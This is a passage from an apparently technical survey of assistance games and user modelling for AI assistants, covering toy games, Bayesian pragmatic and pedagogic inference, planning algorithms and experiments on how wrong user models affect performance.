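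The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a user presses the left button. We let the agent choose between the goal that she presses it at most k times in the next ten rounds and the goal that she presses it more than k times. If she presses left 80% of the time, a capable agent will choose "more than 7" over "at most 7", since the chances are 68% and 32%. It will also choose "at most 8" over "more than 8", at 62% and 38%. We can infer from where its choice switches that her rate is around 0.8, even if nobody gave the agent a model of her.

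Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, and conclude that there is no model-free shortcut to general agents. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with such a model. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needn't contain one. The assistant in a single round of the two-button game is such an agent. It does best by fetching red after a left press whether the user follows that code 60% or 99% of the time, so we can't tell from its behaviour how reliable the user is.

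A user's goal is hidden, so a theorem that assumes full visibility doesn't directly cover an assistant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem states.

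Other results concern memory, where an assistant would keep what it has learned about a particular user. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that faces several possible environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each. The agent needn't distinguish the two environments if the same action works in both.

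Suppose two users have opposite button codes, so that one presses left for red and the other presses left for blue, and the assistant learns after each round whether it fetched the right object. In the first round it can't know which user it has, so no assistant can do well with both. From the second round it can get everything right, but only if it remembers what happened. If two users instead press the same buttons, one out of habit and the other to teach, the assistant should treat them identically, so it doesn't have to tell them apart.

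*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that only have to do well on average. Such an agent must remember a distinction only to the extent that its tasks test it and forgetting it would noticeably lower the agent's score. The assumption is more realistic, since training optimises an average, but the result offers less protection to unusual users. If 99% of users share one code, an assistant can learn to always assume that code and succeed 99% of the time without learning anything about the other 1%.

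These theorems fit the Overcooked results well. The agent's memory held the most information about partners' speeds when the agent had to choose their jobs, and an agent fast enough to do without its partner learned to ignore the partner's speed. But the theorems all assume that the agent performs well in some set of environments. When those environments include partners, this means performing well with those partners, and the theorems don't establish whether real users resemble them.

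### What a designer can't take from these successes

Suppose a company is building an assistant and has to decide what to assume about its users. The successes of model-free agents might suggest that it can skip the question, train on reward and let the agent work people out. There are four reasons why this doesn't follow:

1. The training partners already amount to a model of the user.
2. Different user models can produce the same behaviour and the same reward.
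3. None of these experiments gave an agent a user model to see whether it helped.
4. Designers can't readily inspect or replace what the agent has learned.

Mon-Williams and colleagues had to decide what partners were like before training. Their partners had two skills, each with a constant speed, and took on whatever job the agent chose. A person might get faster with practice, get tired or dislike taking orders from a machine. The agent adapted well to the variation its designers anticipated, but the results don't show how it would handle other kinds. In Woodward and colleagues' experiments, the partner was another learning network, so its habits came from training rather than from anyone's choice. Neither study shows an agent learning to help users without assumptions about what users are like.

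In the block-building task, robots with different user models can earn the same reward. When both shapes are equally likely and the person places her block at the side, the pragmatic robot is much more confident in the low shape than the literal robot is, but both robots complete that shape and earn the same reward. A designer who observed only this behaviour couldn't tell which user model the robot relied on, and training on this reward would not favour either model.

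The difference can matter when the task changes. In the two-button game, suppose the assistant can now ask the user what she wants, which reduces the payoff by 0.1 but guarantees 0.9. If users follow the expected code 95% of the time, the assistant should fetch the object without asking, but if they follow it 80% of the time, it should ask. The original assistant would have learned the same behaviour from both kinds of user, so that behaviour doesn't show whether the new version should ask. Nayebi proves more generally that even perfect choices between simple bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them, although choices between bets at many different odds do.

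The model-free studies don't test whether an explicit user model would help. They vary whether the agent has a memory, how many partners it trains with, whether it can influence them and what it can see. Other researchers have given agents a user model and varied it, but with different agents and tasks.

In this line of work, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supplying agents with a partner model. Its agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of an agent's games were against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Agents that had to work out their opponent during the game ended up cooperating. When Weis and colleagues told agents at the start whether they faced another learner and, if not, gave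 them the opponent's exact strategy, the agents ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain their result by a conflict of interest: agents that adapt during a game are open to pressure, and two such agents push each other towards cooperation. In an assistance game the players want the same thing, so the result does not show that assistants are better off without information about their users. The best possible assistant with a user model is at least as good as the best one without, because it can always ignore the model.

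Woodward and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much a user model could have added in their task. At best, a user model tells the assistant what the user wants, and one of their assistants could already see the target. The pair with this assistant beat the ordinary trained pair by only 0.3 points when the principal could move without penalty and 0.4 when its moves were penalised, though the comparison isn't exact because the principals had trained with different assistants. Even a perfect user model could therefore have added little with the training partner. The people in the study lost far more in the games where the assistant misread them. Any large benefit would have to appear with new users, and an experiment that tests agents only with their training partners would miss it.

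The claim that designers can't inspect or replace what an agent has learned is the least secure of the four, because the tools for doing so are improving. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small component that reads a language model's beliefs about its user from its internal state and can write different ones back. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, writing in a new belief changed the model's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. But each edit also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes on average, so designers can't yet adjust these beliefs one at a time.

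Editing a belief about one user is also different from editing the assumptions that produced it. In Bayes' rule for the assistance game, an edit like Holmov and colleagues' is comparable to changing b, the assistant's current belief. An explicit user model is π^H, the policy that the assistant assumes the user follows. If π^H is wrong, the assistant will misread the user's next action too, and someone would have to correct its belief again. In a trained network, whatever functions as π^H is spread through the weights, where it is much harder to find than a belief about age or income.

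### Choosing partners is choosing a prior

The best reply to all this accepts that the training partners are a user model and argues that they are a perfectly good one. Let z stand for everything that varies between partners, and let p(z) be how often each kind appears in training. An agent with memory that trains on this population learns to maximise

E_{z ~ p(z)} [ total reward with partner z ]

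An ideal Bayesian who started with p(z) as a prior, updated it after every observation and chose the best action each time would maximise the same quantity. So if training finds the best policy, the agent will behave like that Bayesian, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. On this view, a designer who wants to change the assistant's assumptions about users only has to change the partners it trains with.

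*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives the theory behind this argument, and Mikulik and colleagues tested it on 14 small tasks with known ideal solutions. In each task, a recurrent network either predicted the next result from a random source or chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each training episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden probabilities changed between episodes. The trained networks behaved almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian agent would. These tasks are much simpler than learning about a person, but the result shows that ordinary training can produce Bayesian behaviour without an explicit model.

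The two-button game shows how far this goes. Suppose 80% of the training partners press left for red and right for blue, and the other 20% do the reverse. The best assistant assumes the common code at first and succeeds 80% of the time. If it learns after the first round whether it was right, it knows which code the user has and succeeds every time from then on. The table shows what happens when real users differ from the training population, assuming that each user sticks to her own code:

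| Real users with the common training code | First round | Later rounds, with feedback | Later rounds, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

With clear feedback, a bad prior does little harm. If real users are evenly split, the assistant averages 9.5 successes over ten rounds, compared with 9.8 in training. A designer who can expect feedback this clear has a good case for training the agent with a varied population and letting it learn to adapt to each user.

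Without feedback, the assistant can't correct its initial error. Woodward and colleagues' assistants were closer to this case, since they couldn't see the score during an episode. Noisy feedback falls in between. Suppose 95% of training partners use the common code, and everyone presses the wrong button 10% of the time. After one failure, a Bayesian assistant still gives the common code a probability of 68%, because a slip is more likely than an unusual user. It switches only after a second failure in a row. If *every* training partner used the common code, training gave the agent no reason to learn from failure, so a user with the other code might fail in every round.

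The argument also holds only if training finds the best policy, and it often doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues' PPO assistant trained with a fixed, informative partner and still learned to build almost nothing. The argument doesn't fit agents that learn together either, because the partner's behaviour changes throughout training and nobody chooses the resulting prior. It fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' design much better, because the researchers used frozen partners and chose the range of speeds.

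Even where the reply succeeds, the designer still needs a user model. Someone has to decide that 80% of partners will use one code, and the experiments with trained agents can't show whether 80% is right.

Getting this number wrong can reduce reward even in the first round, if the assistant has an alternative to guessing. Suppose it can ask the user about her code before fetching anything, but asking reduces its reward by 0.3, leaving 0.7 for that round. An assistant trained on the 80% population expects 0.8 from guessing, so it learns not to ask. If users are evenly split, it still guesses and can expect only 0.5, less than the 0.7 it would get by asking.

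If the assistant has an explicit user model, the designer can change 0.8 to 0.5 and the same planner will start asking. Without one, the designer has to change the population and retrain the assistant. The designer could avoid some of this retraining by training on many different populations and giving the assistant the proportion of users with each code as an input, but that input would be a simple explicit user model.

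## Solving the game with an explicit model of the human

A designer who writes an explicit user model has to specify how the user chooses her actions. A natural assumption is that she usually chooses the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. In an assistance game, however, the best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this circularity by assuming that both players are perfectly rational and agree on their strategies in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, the 2017 paper that introduced the two-button game, instead looks for behaviour and interpretation that are consistent with each other, and allows the user to make mistakes.

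### The fixed point

The solution consists of four equations. The first describes the person:

π^H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) )

The human is Boltzmann-rational, so she is more likely to choose actions with higher Q, and her rationality coefficient β sets how strongly she favours them. Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she takes action a^H in state s with goal θ. It also depends on a^R, the assistant's current move, which she sees before choosing her own, and on b, the assistant's belief about her goal.

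Including b makes her pedagogic. A literal person would value each action as if the assistant already knew her goal. A pedagogic person gives a higher value to an action that corrects the assistant's false belief, because the assistant will be more useful afterwards.

The second equation is the assistant's update:

b′(θ) ∝ π^H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · b(θ)

This is Bayes' rule again, but the probability of her action now comes from the policy of someone who expects the assistant to interpret her.

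The third gives the assistant's choice:

π^R(s, b) = the a^R that maximises Σ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)

The sum runs over every goal she might have and every reply she might make. The assistant therefore picks the move with the highest average value, given what it believes and how she is likely to respond. Since Q also covers later turns, the assistant may choose a move because her reply will be informative.

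The fourth defines the value itself:

Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = r(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, a^H′, a^R′; θ) ]

The value of this turn, Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn, when the assistant will hold the new belief b′. This is circular, because her policy depends on Q, Q depends on b′, and b′ depends on her policy. The algorithm works backwards to find a *fixed point*, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. On the last turn nothing remains to be learned, so Q is just the reward. On the turn before, the algorithm has already computed the value of every possible belief, and only has to find choice probabilities for her that match the beliefs they produce.

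The two-button game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the assistant fetches red after a left press and blue after a right press. For a principal who wants red, pressing left is then worth 1 and pressing right is worth 0. If β is 1, she presses left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. After a left press, Bayes' rule gives the assistant a 73% probability that she wants red, so it fetches red, as assumed. If β is 5, both probabilities are 99.3%.

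The opposite code also satisfies the equations, as does the deadlock in which the assistant fetches red whatever she presses, so the equations alone don't determine the solution. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* suggests that people settle on whichever solution stands out, such as pressing a red button for a red object, and leaves predicting their choice to later research.

The paper adapts its fixed point from research on teaching, where the teacher's only aim is for the learner to reach the right conclusion. Wang and colleagues show that in pure teaching, repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a single table finds the fixed point. An assistance game is harder because the value of being understood depends on what the players can do afterwards, so the algorithm must also compute that value.

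### Cooking with four recipes

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* tests the solution in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The players earn a reward only if they finish the recipe the person has in mind.

In the simplest version, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. When she waits on the second turn, the pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer that she wants soup.

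With four equally likely recipes, the pairs succeeded at these rates:

| Person's rationality coefficient | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The small gain at a coefficient of 1 makes sense because this person's choices are very noisy. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so she is only e, or about 2.7, times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure. When several of her options are bad, she will often pick one of them, so the robot learns little from her actions. At a coefficient of 5, the ratio is about 148.

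A pragmatic-pedagogic pair with a fairly noisy person (2.5) did about as well as a literal pair with a perfect person. However, both players change between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the robot. The simulated person also behaved exactly as the robot assumed, down to the value of β.

### Predicting her reply to each plan

This circularity makes the games slow to solve. The older approach is also slow, because a coordinator chooses a rule that assigns the principal an action for each possible goal. With three ingredients and the option of waiting, the principal has four actions, so if the goals are four recipes, there are 4^4 = 256 possible rules. Combining each rule with one of the robot's four actions gives 1,024 options per turn.

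Malik and colleagues reduce the 1,024 options to 4. Their planner searches over plans for the robot, and each plan already specifies what the robot will do after every possible human action. The person knows her goal and can see the state, so the planner can work out what each of her actions would earn under a given plan σ:

Q^H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α(s′)

Here s includes her goal, a^R is the robot's first move under the plan, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and α(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with whatever the plan prescribes after a^H. A rational person takes the action with the highest value. The planner can therefore ignore all her other options and record the value of the plan as

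α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Q^H(s, a^H, σ)

where the maximum is over her actions. This is a *Bellman update*, the standard step for working out the value of a situation from the values of those that might follow it. Malik and colleagues prove that their version still finds the best pair of strategies.

In the two-button game, the robot has four plans, the four columns of the earlier payoff table. For each plan, the planner assumes the principal picks her best button for each goal, which gives average rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. It doesn't have to examine all sixteen pairs. This also removes the deadlock, because a plan that ignores the buttons has a lower average reward than one that uses them, though the two perfect codes still tie.

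The standard method took 395 seconds to solve the game with two ingredients and three recipes, while the new method took 0.11 seconds. With six recipes, the new method took 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one needed five seconds. The new method still slows down as ingredients are added, because both players have more actions and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. For larger games, Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to approximate planners.

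Their method also accepts a wider range of user models. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The Boltzmann rule can set those weights, but so can any other rule based on Q^H.

### Which player makes the difference?

Malik and colleagues used this flexibility to separate the two players' contributions. They trained robots with four different user models and tested each robot with four kinds of simulated person, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. These are the proportions of games in which the pair made the right dish:

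| Simulated person | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

When both players were rational but literal, they succeeded 70% of the time. Making only the robot pragmatic raised this to 74%, while making only the person pedagogic raised it to 100%. In this kitchen, almost all of the benefit came from the person being pedagogic, and a literal robot could use her signals as long as it assumed she was rational. The cooking results in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* might have a similar explanation, although that paper uses a different kitchen and a human who is usually noisier.

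If the person matters this much, we need to know whether real people teach. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 participants, mostly men with a technical background, cooked with a pragmatic robot and a literal one. Each task took two steps and had two to five possible recipes. Across all tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better than the literal robot with five recipes and about as well with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

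Participants knew that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other was an "observer", but many said they acted the same way with both. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. This is some evidence that people teach without prompting, but the sample is tiny, and the labels had already suggested the idea of teaching to them.

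### One round of reasoning

Even the faster method has to plan many turns ahead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask when a single human action is enough to identify the goal, letting the robot skip most of this planning. They use the block-building task, starting with two blocks already stacked. The goal is to complete either an L or a lower shape. The person moves before the robot, unlike in the kitchen task.

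Let b be the robot's starting probability for the low shape. If she places a block at the side, a literal robot raises the probability to at most

2b / (1 + b)

This is the general limit on literal inference with k = 1 and m = 2. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to one third, so an L is still more likely and the robot completes one. The same happens whenever b is below one third.

To get past the limit, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build four players, each reasoning about the previous one:

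1. A literal person, who acts as if she were building alone.
2. A literal robot, which interprets her moves on that assumption.
3. A pedagogic person, who predicts how the literal robot would respond to each move and chooses accordingly.
4. A pragmatic robot, which assumes it is working with the pedagogic person.

Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal robot is itself Boltzmann-rational with a coefficient of 1. After a block at the side, it gives the low shape a probability of one third. Putting its own block at the side would then earn 0.67 points on average and putting it on top would earn 1.33, so it chooses the side 34% of the time. After a block on top it is certain she wants an L, and it chooses the side 88% of the time. From these figures the pedagogic person can work out what to expect from each move:

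| Her goal | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 points | −0.24 points |
| L | 1.32 points | 1.76 points |

The human's best move is to place a block at the side if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the L. If she is perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot can be certain of her goal after one move. If her choices are noisy, it can't be certain, but it still does better than the literal robot. With the same values for her moves, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape from 20% to 71% when her coefficient is 5, and to 95% when it is 10.

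Oddly, this argument depends on the imagined literal robot making occasional mistakes. If it always made its best move, it would answer a side block with a top block and a top block with a side block. Either move would then produce an L, so the pedagogic person would have no reason to prefer one, and the pragmatic robot would learn nothing new. As the mistakes become rarer, the difference in value between her options shrinks, so the pragmatic robot has to assume that she is sensitive to smaller and smaller differences.

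### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the third and fourth players are the best possible pair for the whole game when two conditions hold:

- Each goal has its own set of best moves for the pedagogic person, and no move appears in two sets.
- Signalling loses nothing, so after any of these moves the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along.

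They call such a game *action-separable*. In the proof, the robot knows the goal after her move and can then play as well as a fully informed partner. By the second condition, her move hasn't reduced what the pair can earn, so they earn as much as a fully informed team, which is the most any pair can earn.

The block task meets both conditions, but several simple games don't. In the one-button game, each press loses points, so the second condition fails. The two-button game fails the first condition because the literal robot learns nothing from either button and responds to both in the same way, so the pedagogic person has no reason to choose one over the other. The best pair in that game earns a perfect score, but this method needs an initial difference between the actions to find it.

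The first condition also requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game has far more possible houses than actions, so a single move can't settle which house is the goal. An action that leaves several goals possible might still be useful, but the theorem doesn't cover such games.

Checking the conditions is quick. After solving the fully informed version of the game, the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. For 100 goals and 100 actions on each side, that is on the order of a million steps. If the game doesn't meet the conditions, the algorithm reports this and doesn't return a strategy.

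This speed is consistent with the result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues that even one-round games are hard to solve in general, because their proof uses games with more goals than signals. Suppose the principal has three buttons and a hundred possible goals, and each action of the assistant satisfies some of the goals. The players have to pick three assistant actions that together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be hard, and it stays hard even when the buttons have no other effect on reward. In an action-separable game every goal has its own signal, so the players never face this choice.

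### An assistant that ignores the person

The block task is less convincing as a demonstration of interpretation. These are the points for each combination of moves:

| Her goal and move | Assistant places a block at the side | Assistant places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape, side | 2 | 0 |
| Low shape, top | 0 | −2 |
| L, side | 0 | 2 |
| L, top | 2 | 0 |

The pragmatic assistant takes a side block to mean the low shape and a top block to mean the L. In both cases, its best reply is to place its own block at the side. An assistant programmed to always place its block there would also earn 2 points for either goal, provided that the person knew this and placed the other block herself.

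Interpreting her literally is worse here than ignoring her. If b is 0.2, a literal assistant that always makes its best move earns 2 points when she wants an L and 0 when she wants the low shape. It averages 1.6 points, while the assistant that ignores her averages 2.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the pragmatic robot as *corrigible*, because the person can get the shape she wants whatever the robot believed at first. This is equally true of the robot that never forms a belief. The step completes the shape, so the robot has no further use for what it has learned. The two robots would earn different rewards if each then had to build a second copy by itself, because the pragmatic robot would know which shape to build and the other would have to guess.

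In the simulations, the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty, while the literal robot's stops at the limit. This confirms the calculation, but a robot with the right belief isn't necessarily more useful. A better test would use a game like the two-button game, in which different goals call for different replies.

### Bayesian inference inside trained agents

The methods so far plan with a user model from the start, but a designer can also combine explicit inference with model-free training. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained a teacher and a learner this way. Each agent uses a simulated robot arm to move three coloured blocks, and there are 35 possible goals, such as putting two blocks close together or building a stack.

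The teacher first learns to reach every goal. It then demonstrates one, and the learner has to infer which goal it was. For a demonstration d with states s₁, s₂ and so on, and actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the learner calculates

P(g | d) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

where π is the learner's *own* policy. In effect, it works out which goal would have made it behave like the teacher. The teacher tells it whether the answer is right, and if so, the learner adds the demonstration to the experience it trains on. It then practises reaching the goal it inferred.

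Either agent can also receive an extra reward of 1 for reaching a goal if it can recognise the goal from its own actions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call a teacher with this reward pedagogical and a learner with it pragmatic. "Pragmatic" has a different meaning here, because the learner doesn't reason about the teacher's intention to inform. But the learner uses its own policy as its model of the teacher, and the extra reward probably makes that policy more like a pedagogical teacher's.

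Caselles-Dupré and colleagues first tried the idea on a task with coloured balls. Drawing pink and then orange achieves one goal, while drawing orange and then pink achieves that goal and another. An ordinary teacher used both orders and could recognise its own goal 82% of the time. A pedagogical teacher always chose the unambiguous order and could recognise its goal 100% of the time.

With the robot arms, 64% of an ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous in a set of difficult cases, compared with 9% for a pedagogical teacher. The next table shows how well the learners did. Each score multiplies the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its success at reaching them:

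| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the extra reward | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teacher only | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Learner only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The learner's extra reward helped more than the teacher's when there were few demonstrations. All four pairs did fairly well with many demonstrations, because a learner can eventually manage with ambiguous examples.

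Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also replaced the Bayesian calculation with a network trained to predict the goal directly from a demonstration. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network identified 46% of goals and the Bayesian learner 69%. With 1,000, the network identified 82% and the Bayesian learner 85%. The explicit calculation therefore needed much less data, but it relied on an unusually good model of the teacher. Teacher and learner had identical bodies, the same kind of network and similar training, so the learner's own behaviour was a good guide to the teacher's. A person moving blocks by hand would resemble the robot's policy much less closely.

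Neither agent modelled the other as an individual. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) built a teacher that models each learner. It watches the learner, estimates what they know, and picks the demonstration whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort of giving it. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that treated all learners alike, especially when it estimated their knowledge accurately.

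Later hybrids use language models. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a system that keeps an explicit probability for every goal. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to give a particular instruction. The system identified goals much more accurately than methods that used only actions or took instructions literally.

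Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move the calculation into training. Their language model watches someone act, lists possible goals or other mental states, and gives each one a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

Σ qᵢ · log( P(actions | hypothesis i) · P(hypothesis i) ) − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first sum rewards explanations that make the person's actions likely, and the second term discourages putting all the probability on one explanation. For a given list of explanations, the reward is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to the product inside the first logarithm, which is Bayes' rule. For example, if two explanations have products of 0.03 and 0.01, the best probabilities are 75% and 25%.

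A planner or another language model supplies P(actions | hypothesis i), so nobody has to label the person's real goals. The trained language model then answers in a single pass, without running the planner. Zhang and colleagues found that small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than methods that do the full calculation each time. However, training moves the user model from a replaceable planner into the language model's weights, so correcting it requires retraining.

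### What each method needs to know about the user

None of these methods discovers from scratch how people behave. Each needs a description of the user, and the descriptions differ:

| Method | How the user chooses | What she knows about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* | By value, with a known amount of noise | Its belief and current move |
| Malik and colleagues | By any stated rule based on value | Its plan, including its response to each action |
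| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | By best response to an imagined literal robot | Its starting belief, and how a literal robot would update it |
| Caselles-Dupré and colleagues | As the learner itself would | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | As a planner or language model predicts | Whatever that predictor assumes |

The first three methods also need a complete list of goals, the prior probability of each and the reward for every outcome. The Caselles-Dupré learner also needs a list of goals, along with feedback during training on whether it inferred the right one.

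The column about her knowledge contains the most demanding assumptions. A person can't see an assistant's belief. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* assumes that she can estimate it from the assistant's behaviour, and treats her errors as part of the noise in her choices. But a person can be consistently wrong. In the kitchen example, if she wants salad and mistakenly thinks the robot already knows this, she might wait for it to add the spinach. A pragmatic robot would take her waiting as a sign that she wanted soup.

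One remedy is to model the person's estimate of the AI's beliefs separately. A user model in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents what the person knows, what she thinks the AI believes, and what she is trying to achieve. The AI can then interpret an action that makes sense only because she has misjudged the AI's beliefs. However, the designer has to supply both her goals and what she thinks the AI believes, so the problem of finding out what she thinks the AI believes remains.

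The assistant can also try to correct her estimate. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), an AI learner tracks what its human teacher thinks it has learned and bases its feedback to her on that. In a study with people, this feedback improved their interactions with the learner.

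## When the model of the user is wrong

A designer usually has to choose a user model before meeting any users. Some users will choose actions partly to inform the assistant, and others will only do the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it does more harm to take a teacher's actions literally or to treat a user's actions as teaching when they aren't.

### Ranking the four pairs

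Let H₀ be the literal principal and R₀ the literal assistant, which gives the best response to her. H₁ is the pedagogic principal, who adapts to R₀, and R₁ is the pragmatic assistant, which gives the best response to H₁. U is a pair's average payoff, measured either in reward or in how often the assistant identifies the goal. Milli and Dragan rank the four pairs in three steps:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
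- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with the literal assistant as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The second step assumes less than the others. The principal can be irrational in many ways, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make things worse. Therefore, a literal assistant with a pedagogic principal always does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal principal.

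Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assistant is the safer choice. This is true in the worst case, since the pragmatic assistant has the lowest payoff of all with a literal principal. But a designer can't choose who uses the assistant, so the better choice on average depends on how much a pragmatic assistant gains with people who teach and loses with people who don't. The ranking doesn't show the size of either.

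The gain was larger in the cooking game of Malik and colleagues. With a noisy person, the pragmatic robot's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the literal robot's if she was teaching and 7 points lower if she wasn't. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice on average if more than about a quarter of people teach.

### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the danger with a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people take the pavement.

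Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot calculates

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

A pragmatic robot sets the chance that she would take the pavement if grass were permitted to 0 instead of ½, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. It is wrong whenever a literal person could have used the grass but happened to take the pavement. Later evidence can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and the robot's probability that grass is permitted is already 0. If she crosses the grass the next day, the robot's model can't explain it under either possibility.

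If each robot simply had to guess, both would guess "forbidden" after seeing her take the pavement, and their accuracy would be the same. The difference appears when the robot can do something about its doubts. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the robot can ask first, which guarantees a payoff of 0.9. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pragmatic robot doesn't. These are the average payoffs:

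| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 0.95 | 1 |
| Literal | 0.925 | 0.75 |

In this example, the pragmatic robot gains 0.05 with a teacher and loses 0.175 with anyone else, so it is the better choice only if more than 78% of people teach. A designer can reduce the problem by assuming that teachers are imperfect. If teachers are assumed to take the grass only 90% of the time when it is allowed, seeing someone on the pavement leaves a 9% chance that grass is allowed, and the robot can still revise that estimate.

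### People who were trying to teach

To see which robot does better with real people, Milli and Dragan reused data from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants (two were excluded for missing data) moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, participants only had to score points, while in the other half they also earned a bonus based on how well someone who had watched them did on a different grid.

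The people who were teaching instead went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and on average looped back 1.38 times over squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Ho and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm, which assumes a literal demonstrator, recovered the rewards better from the teachers' routes. This agrees with the second step of the ranking.

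Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pragmatic robot guess the reward function from each person's route. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. Literal robot, person teaching
2. Pragmatic robot, person teaching
3. Literal robot, person not teaching
4. Pragmatic robot, person not teaching

The difference between the top two robots was small enough to be chance, but theory predicted that the pragmatic robot would clearly win. It did win when simulated teachers behaved exactly as its model assumed. That model was a leading one from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these participants, so the robot failed because real teachers differed from even a good model of them.

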